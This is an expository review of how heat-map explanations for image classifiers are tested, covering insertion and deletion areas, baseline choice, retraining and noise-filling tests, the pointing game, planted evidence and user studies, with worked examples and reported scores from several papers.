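One query is enough to test whether a set of pixels is sufficient. A heat map is harder to test because it scores every pixel, and nobody knows a pixel's true importance. All tests of heat maps are therefore indirect. Some use only the classifier. Others compare the map with people's annotations or with evidence planted in a known place, or measure how well people who see the map can predict the classifier's answers.

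### Insertion and deletion

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two most common tests in the same paper as RISE. The deletion test starts with the complete image, hides pixels from the highest-ranked down, and records the class score after each step. The insertion test starts with a baseline image and adds the original pixels in the same order. Each test's result is the area under the curve that plots the class score against the share of pixels hidden or added. For class scores h₀ to hₙ, recorded at equal steps, the area is

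(1/n) · Σ (hₖ₋₁ + hₖ) / 2,

where k runs from 1 to n. This is the average height of the curve. With a good map, the score should fall early in the deletion test and rise early in the insertion test, so a low deletion area and a high insertion area are better.

In the four-region example, the classifier keeps the label when C is visible or A and B are both visible. If the class score is 1 when it keeps the label and 0 otherwise, three possible rankings give these results:

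| Ranking | Scores while hiding | Deletion | Scores while adding | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B, D | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.375 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 |
| A, B, C, D | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.625 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.625 |
| D, A, B, C | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.875 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.375 |

The first ranking is the best possible on both tests. Its deletion area is still well above zero because, in this example, hiding any single region doesn't change the label. The deletion score depends on how soon the hidden pixels form a necessary set, and the insertion score depends on how soon the visible pixels form a sufficient set.

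Petsiuk and colleagues use a constant baseline for deletion and a blurred one for insertion, which raised the insertion scores of all the methods they compared. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) uses a blurred image in both tests, and Chen and colleagues use zero in both, so scores from different papers are not comparable. For example, RISE has an insertion area of 0.727 on ResNet50 in Petsiuk and colleagues' 2018 paper, and 0.492 on the larger ResNet-101 in Chen and colleagues' tests, which also used 500 masks instead of 8,000.

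### From 2018 to 2026

The original results for ResNet50 on ImageNet are now mainly of historical interest:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 |

RISE did best on both tests, and researchers still compare other methods with it. But search methods, which test combinations of regions while they build the ranking, now do better. Chen and colleagues compared their search method, LiMA, with older methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that a ResNet-101 classified correctly. Integrated Gradients, in the last row, adds up gradients while the image fades in from a baseline.

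| Method | Deletion | Insertion | μFidelity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiMA | 0.057 | 0.654 | 0.420 |
| RISE | 0.110 | 0.492 | 0.383 |
| HSIC | 0.087 | 0.445 | 0.581 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.194 | 0.288 | 0.140 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.052 | 0.148 | 0.182 |

Insertion and deletion depend only on the order of the pixels. μFidelity also uses the importance scores themselves, correlating them with the fall in the class score after hiding the pixels. HSIC does best on μFidelity, but LiMA clearly beats it on insertion and deletion. Integrated Gradients has the best deletion score and the worst insertion score, so which map is best depends heavily on the test.

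Some recent methods are designed to do well on these tests. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to draw maps with a low deletion area and a high insertion area. Sorting has no useful gradient, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation. Training needs gradients from the classifier, so this is a white-box method. Its maps for a vision transformer scored 0.138 for deletion and 0.611 for insertion on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, averaged over black, grey and blurred baselines. Three further training steps on each test image improved these scores to 0.122 and 0.649. The strongest earlier method in the comparison, Transformer Input Sampling, scored 0.142 and 0.638.

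When a program has been trained on the measures used to test it, a high score mainly shows that the training worked. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures are only proxies for explanation quality, and they report that the advantage also held on measures they had not trained on. During training, they had to rank regions instead of single pixels, because a network that ranks single pixels could learn to exploit fine artefacts that disrupt the classifier.

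A change can also improve one of the two areas and worsen the other. Gu and colleagues gave a greedy search a better starting set. On photographs that ResNet-101 classified correctly, this raised the insertion area from 0.841 to 0.848, which is an improvement, but it also raised the deletion area from 0.130 to 0.142, which is worse.

### The starfish and the bison

Petsiuk and colleagues argue that a sharp drop during deletion indicates a good map, because removing the cause of a decision should change the decision. Chockler and colleagues reply that this assumes a single sufficient set. In their example, ReX's map of a starfish photograph has four separate peaks, each with its own sufficient set. The insertion area of 0.97 suggests an excellent map, but the deletion area of 0.32 suggests a poor one, because the classifier keeps recognising starfish until the program has deleted pixels from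 all four peaks. A bison photograph whose map has a single peak has a deletion area of only 0.1. They conclude that the deletion area reflects the image and the classifier more than the explanation.

They are right that deletion areas for different images are not comparable. This alone doesn't make the test unfair, however, because two maps of the same starfish photograph face the same four sets. A more serious problem is that the best order for one test can be bad for the other. Suppose that a classifier keeps the label when A and B are both visible, or when C and D are:

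| Ranking | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| A, C, B, D | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The first ranking completes a sufficient pair as early as possible. The second breaks both pairs as early as possible, so it does better on deletion and worse on insertion. No ranking of these four regions is best on both tests. A method designed to find sufficient sets, such as ReX, will therefore tend to do worse on deletion whenever an image has more than one sufficient set.

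A poor ranking can also have a low deletion area. In Chockler and colleagues' comparison on ResNet50 and ImageNet, the nearly random order from KernelSHAP had a deletion area of 0.26, better than LIME (0.33), ReX (0.34), RISE (0.37) and Grad-CAM (0.41). The best result, 0.10, came from GradientSHAP, a gradient-based method with diffuse maps and a mediocre insertion area. Holes scattered over the whole picture probably damage all the evidence at once and create an unfamiliar texture. A sharp drop in the classifier's score is therefore good evidence for a map only if hiding the same number of random pixels lowers the score much more slowly.

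Two photographs can illustrate the argument about alternatives but not establish it, and the starfish's 0.32 is close to ReX's average of 0.34. A better test would count the sufficient sets in many images and check whether the count predicts the deletion area. ReX's developers also have an interest in the outcome, since ReX didn't come first on deletion in any of their twelve combinations of network and image collection. Their areas aren't comparable with those from 2018 because they divide each curve by the class score of the complete image, which is also why an insertion area can exceed 1.

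Even the ranking of the methods varies between studies. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, also tested ResNet50 on ImageNet and found that Grad-CAM did better than Integrated Gradients on deletion. Chockler and colleagues found the reverse by a wide margin, with deletion scores of 0.41 for Grad-CAM and 0.18 for Integrated Gradients.

Another objection, from Elisha and colleagues, is that the standard tests follow only one label's score. A map may be meant to show why the classifier chose "husky" rather than "shih-tzu". Deletion can't test whether it does, because hiding features that all dogs share also lowers the score for "husky". Their alternative hides the pixels that supposedly favour one label over the other and measures the area under the difference between the two class scores. It needs only class scores, so an outside observer can use it too.

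### Scoring a method with its own masking

RISE and the usual deletion test both hide pixels by setting them to zero, so a method and its test can share the same error. For example, missingness bias can cause a map made with black masks to mark irrelevant parts of a brain scan as evidence for a tumour. A deletion test with black pixels would then hide those parts first, the "tumour" score would drop early, and the wrong map would get a good result.

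Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, show that the choice of baseline can determine which method scores best. They consider a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Setting a pixel to zero lowers the score by the pixel's weight times its value. RISE and the sliding window rank pixels by this product, so they are optimal when the test sets pixels to zero. If the test adds random noise to pixels instead, the average change depends only on the weight. Picard and colleagues conclude that methods based on the plain gradient, which for this classifier is the weight, are then optimal.

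The ranking of two pixels can depend on how the image is changed. If pixel P has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 1, and pixel Q has a value of 0.5 and a weight of 1.5, setting each to zero changes the score by 0.9 for P and 0.75 for Q, so P matters more. Adding noise between 0 and 1 changes the score by an average of 0.5 for P and 0.75 for Q, so Q matters more. Each ranking is correct for the change that produced it.

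Real networks show the same instability. Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 methods on ResNet50 with 11 baselines, and the ranking of the methods on the deletion test changed greatly with the baseline. The ranking on the insertion test was much more stable, but they distrust it because about 80% of the area under the insertion curve came from images that were far from the training images, as measured by the network's internal values. The insertion test starts with an almost completely hidden image, so a method can do well by finding pixels that quickly make the image look normal to the network. Most of the area under the deletion curve comes from early steps, when the image is still largely intact.

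Chockler and colleagues reject deletion and keep insertion, while Picard and colleagues think deletion could be reliable if someone finds a better baseline. Elisha and colleagues report that the trends in their own measures stayed the same with blur, noise and other fills, but they compared only five methods on each type of network. A test of a black-box method should at least include a baseline that the method didn't use and a random ranking as a control.

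### Retraining and noise

A class score may fall on a masked copy because of missingness bias. Picard and colleagues trace this objection to Hooker and three co-authors, who proposed a retraining test in 2019. The test hides, for example, the top-ranked 30% of pixels in every training and test image, trains a new network on the masked training images, and measures its accuracy on the masked test images. Because the new network was trained with masks, a drop in accuracy should reflect lost information. If the drop is no larger than when random pixels are hidden, the ranking is no better than a random one at identifying informative pixels.

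Retraining removes one cause of error but introduces others. The test examines a new network, which may use evidence that the original ignored. In the four-region example, a network trained without C could learn to rely on A and B, and its accuracy would not fall even though C was correctly ranked first. The positions of the hidden pixels can also reveal the label, as in Carter and colleagues' experiments with 5% of the pixels. Comparing five methods at five levels of masking requires training 25 new networks, and an outside observer has neither the training images nor the means to retrain a commercial product.

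Noise-based replacement takes much less computation. It gives each hidden pixel a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little random noise, which makes the outline of the mask hard to detect, and then queries the original classifier. Schinagl and colleagues used a test of this kind, called ROAD, as one of their additional checks. But if the hidden pixels are scattered, their neighbours' average is often close to the original value, so the test hardly removes any evidence. It therefore suits compact regions better than isolated pixels, although in a large region the filling becomes a blur and may still show the coarse shape of the object.

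### Comparing the map with people's annotations

The pointing game is the simplest test against annotations. If a map's highest-scoring pixel lies inside the box that people have drawn around the object, it counts as a hit. The accuracy is the number of hits divided by the number of hits and misses, averaged over the object classes. Petsiuk and colleagues used two collections of photographs, PASCAL VOC and COCO:

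| Network and collection | RISE | Best white-box method |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, VOC | 87.3% | 80.0% |
| VGG16, COCO | 50.7% | 49.6% |
| ResNet50, VOC | 88.9% | 90.6% |
| ResNet50, COCO | 55.6% | 58.4% |

These figures need a chance level for comparison, because if a box covers 60% of the picture, a random pixel would hit it 60% of the time. The game also uses only the highest-valued pixel, so a map that is noise everywhere else can still score a hit.

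Petsiuk and colleagues themselves warn against relying on annotations. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "car" because it shows a road. A correct map peaks on the road, outside the box around the car, so it counts as a miss, while a wrong map that peaks on the car counts as a hit. Because the game tests the map and the classifier together, either could be at fault for a miss.

Chen and colleagues found a real case of this kind in a photograph of a clownfish. HSIC's map appeared to locate the fish better than LiMA's, but the score for the correct label did not rise when the program revealed HSIC's top regions. LiMA's regions included some of the background, and the network classified the fish correctly when the program revealed them.

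Chockler and colleagues count overlap with hand-drawn outlines as a sign of quality, but they also write that a good explanation should reveal what the classifier uses even if people find it unintuitive. On the VOC image collection with ResNet50, 64% of the pixels in ReX's sufficient sets lay inside the outline, compared with 32% for Grad-CAM. On the ECSSD collection, Grad-CAM was ahead, with 67% to ReX's 62%.

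### Planted evidence

A test is more informative if the experimenter controls where the evidence is, as Sun and colleagues did by pasting in a red panda. Even then, the classifier may need only the panda's face, so a correct map may cover only a fraction of the pasted area.

Chockler and colleagues instead planted irrelevant pixels by putting black patches on ImageNet photographs in places where the label did not change. They then extracted a sufficient set of pixels from each tool's ranking and measured how much of it lay outside the patch. With ResNet50, the share was 97% for ReX, 89% for LIME, 88% for RISE and 85% for Grad-CAM. KernelSHAP's nearly random order reached 92%, which suggests that the patches covered only about 8% of the image. ReX therefore avoided the patches, while LIME, RISE and Grad-CAM selected pixels from them slightly more often than chance. The test cannot detect a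 map's errors in the rest of the picture.

An experimenter can also plant a cue during training, as Ribeiro and colleagues did when they taught a classifier to recognise wolves by the snow. The experimenter then has to check that the classifier uses the cue, for example by adding it to pictures of another class and recording how often the label changes. Without this check, a map that misses the cue might be correct, because the classifier may not use it.

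*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) avoids the problem by simulating the classifier. The experimenters decide in advance which part of the input determines the answer, so they can make heat maps that overlap with that part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Each participant sees maps at only one of these levels, first learning from examples with the correct answer and then predicting the simulated classifier's answers. Any difference between the four groups should come from the correctness of the maps. The inputs are plots of values over time, so the results may not apply to photographs.

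### Do heat maps help people?

Few user studies isolate the effect of correct maps in this way, and many measure something other than prediction. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), participants see a heat map and a masked image showing only the map's top-ranked region, then name the object. This tests whether people can recognise the region, not whether the classifier used it. A correct map would fail the test if the network relied on pixels that mean nothing to people, as in Carter and colleagues' experiments.

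In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people from 21 countries saw maps for photographs with at least two objects and had to say which object each map was about. This is a useful check that a map is specific to its label, but it doesn't show that people can predict what the classifier will do with another picture. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated how much they agreed that a map gave them enough information and made them trust the classification. These ratings measure opinions, so a convincing map of a faulty classifier could score highly.

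*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) measured experts' accuracy on a task they did with a classifier whose outputs were explained through named concepts. Some of the experts could correct these concepts. Experts were right 75% of the time with concepts and corrections alone, and 81.7% of the time when they also had heat maps. The 6.7-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09 in a one-sided test), and the expert sample was too small, according to the paper. Being able to correct the concepts barely changed the experts' accuracy (78.6% with corrections, 78% without). Among lay participants, it raised accuracy only for those who worked with an inaccurate classifier.

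*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a larger improvement. Three radiologists assessed 912 CT images, first without heat maps and then with maps from Grad-CAM. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. But they assessed the same images both times, always in the same order, so familiarity may account for some of the gain in accuracy and speed. A map that highlights a suspicious spot also reveals part of the classifier's answer. To separate these effects, a study would need one group that reads the scans twice without help and another that gets the classifier's answer but no map.

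Heat maps hardly helped people predict the classifier's scores in Shitole and colleagues' study of 60 students, which is the clearest evidence on prediction. *Sparks of Explainability* reports human experiments on real tasks in which some methods did help people predict a classifier's answers. However, none of the faithfulness measures examined (automatic measures of how well a map matches the classifier's behaviour) predicted which methods would help, or when. Chen and colleagues argue for judging explanations by objective measures rather than by people. This is reasonable for testing whether a map describes the classifier correctly, but a good insertion or deletion score is no evidence that a radiologist with the map will catch more of the classifier's mistakes.
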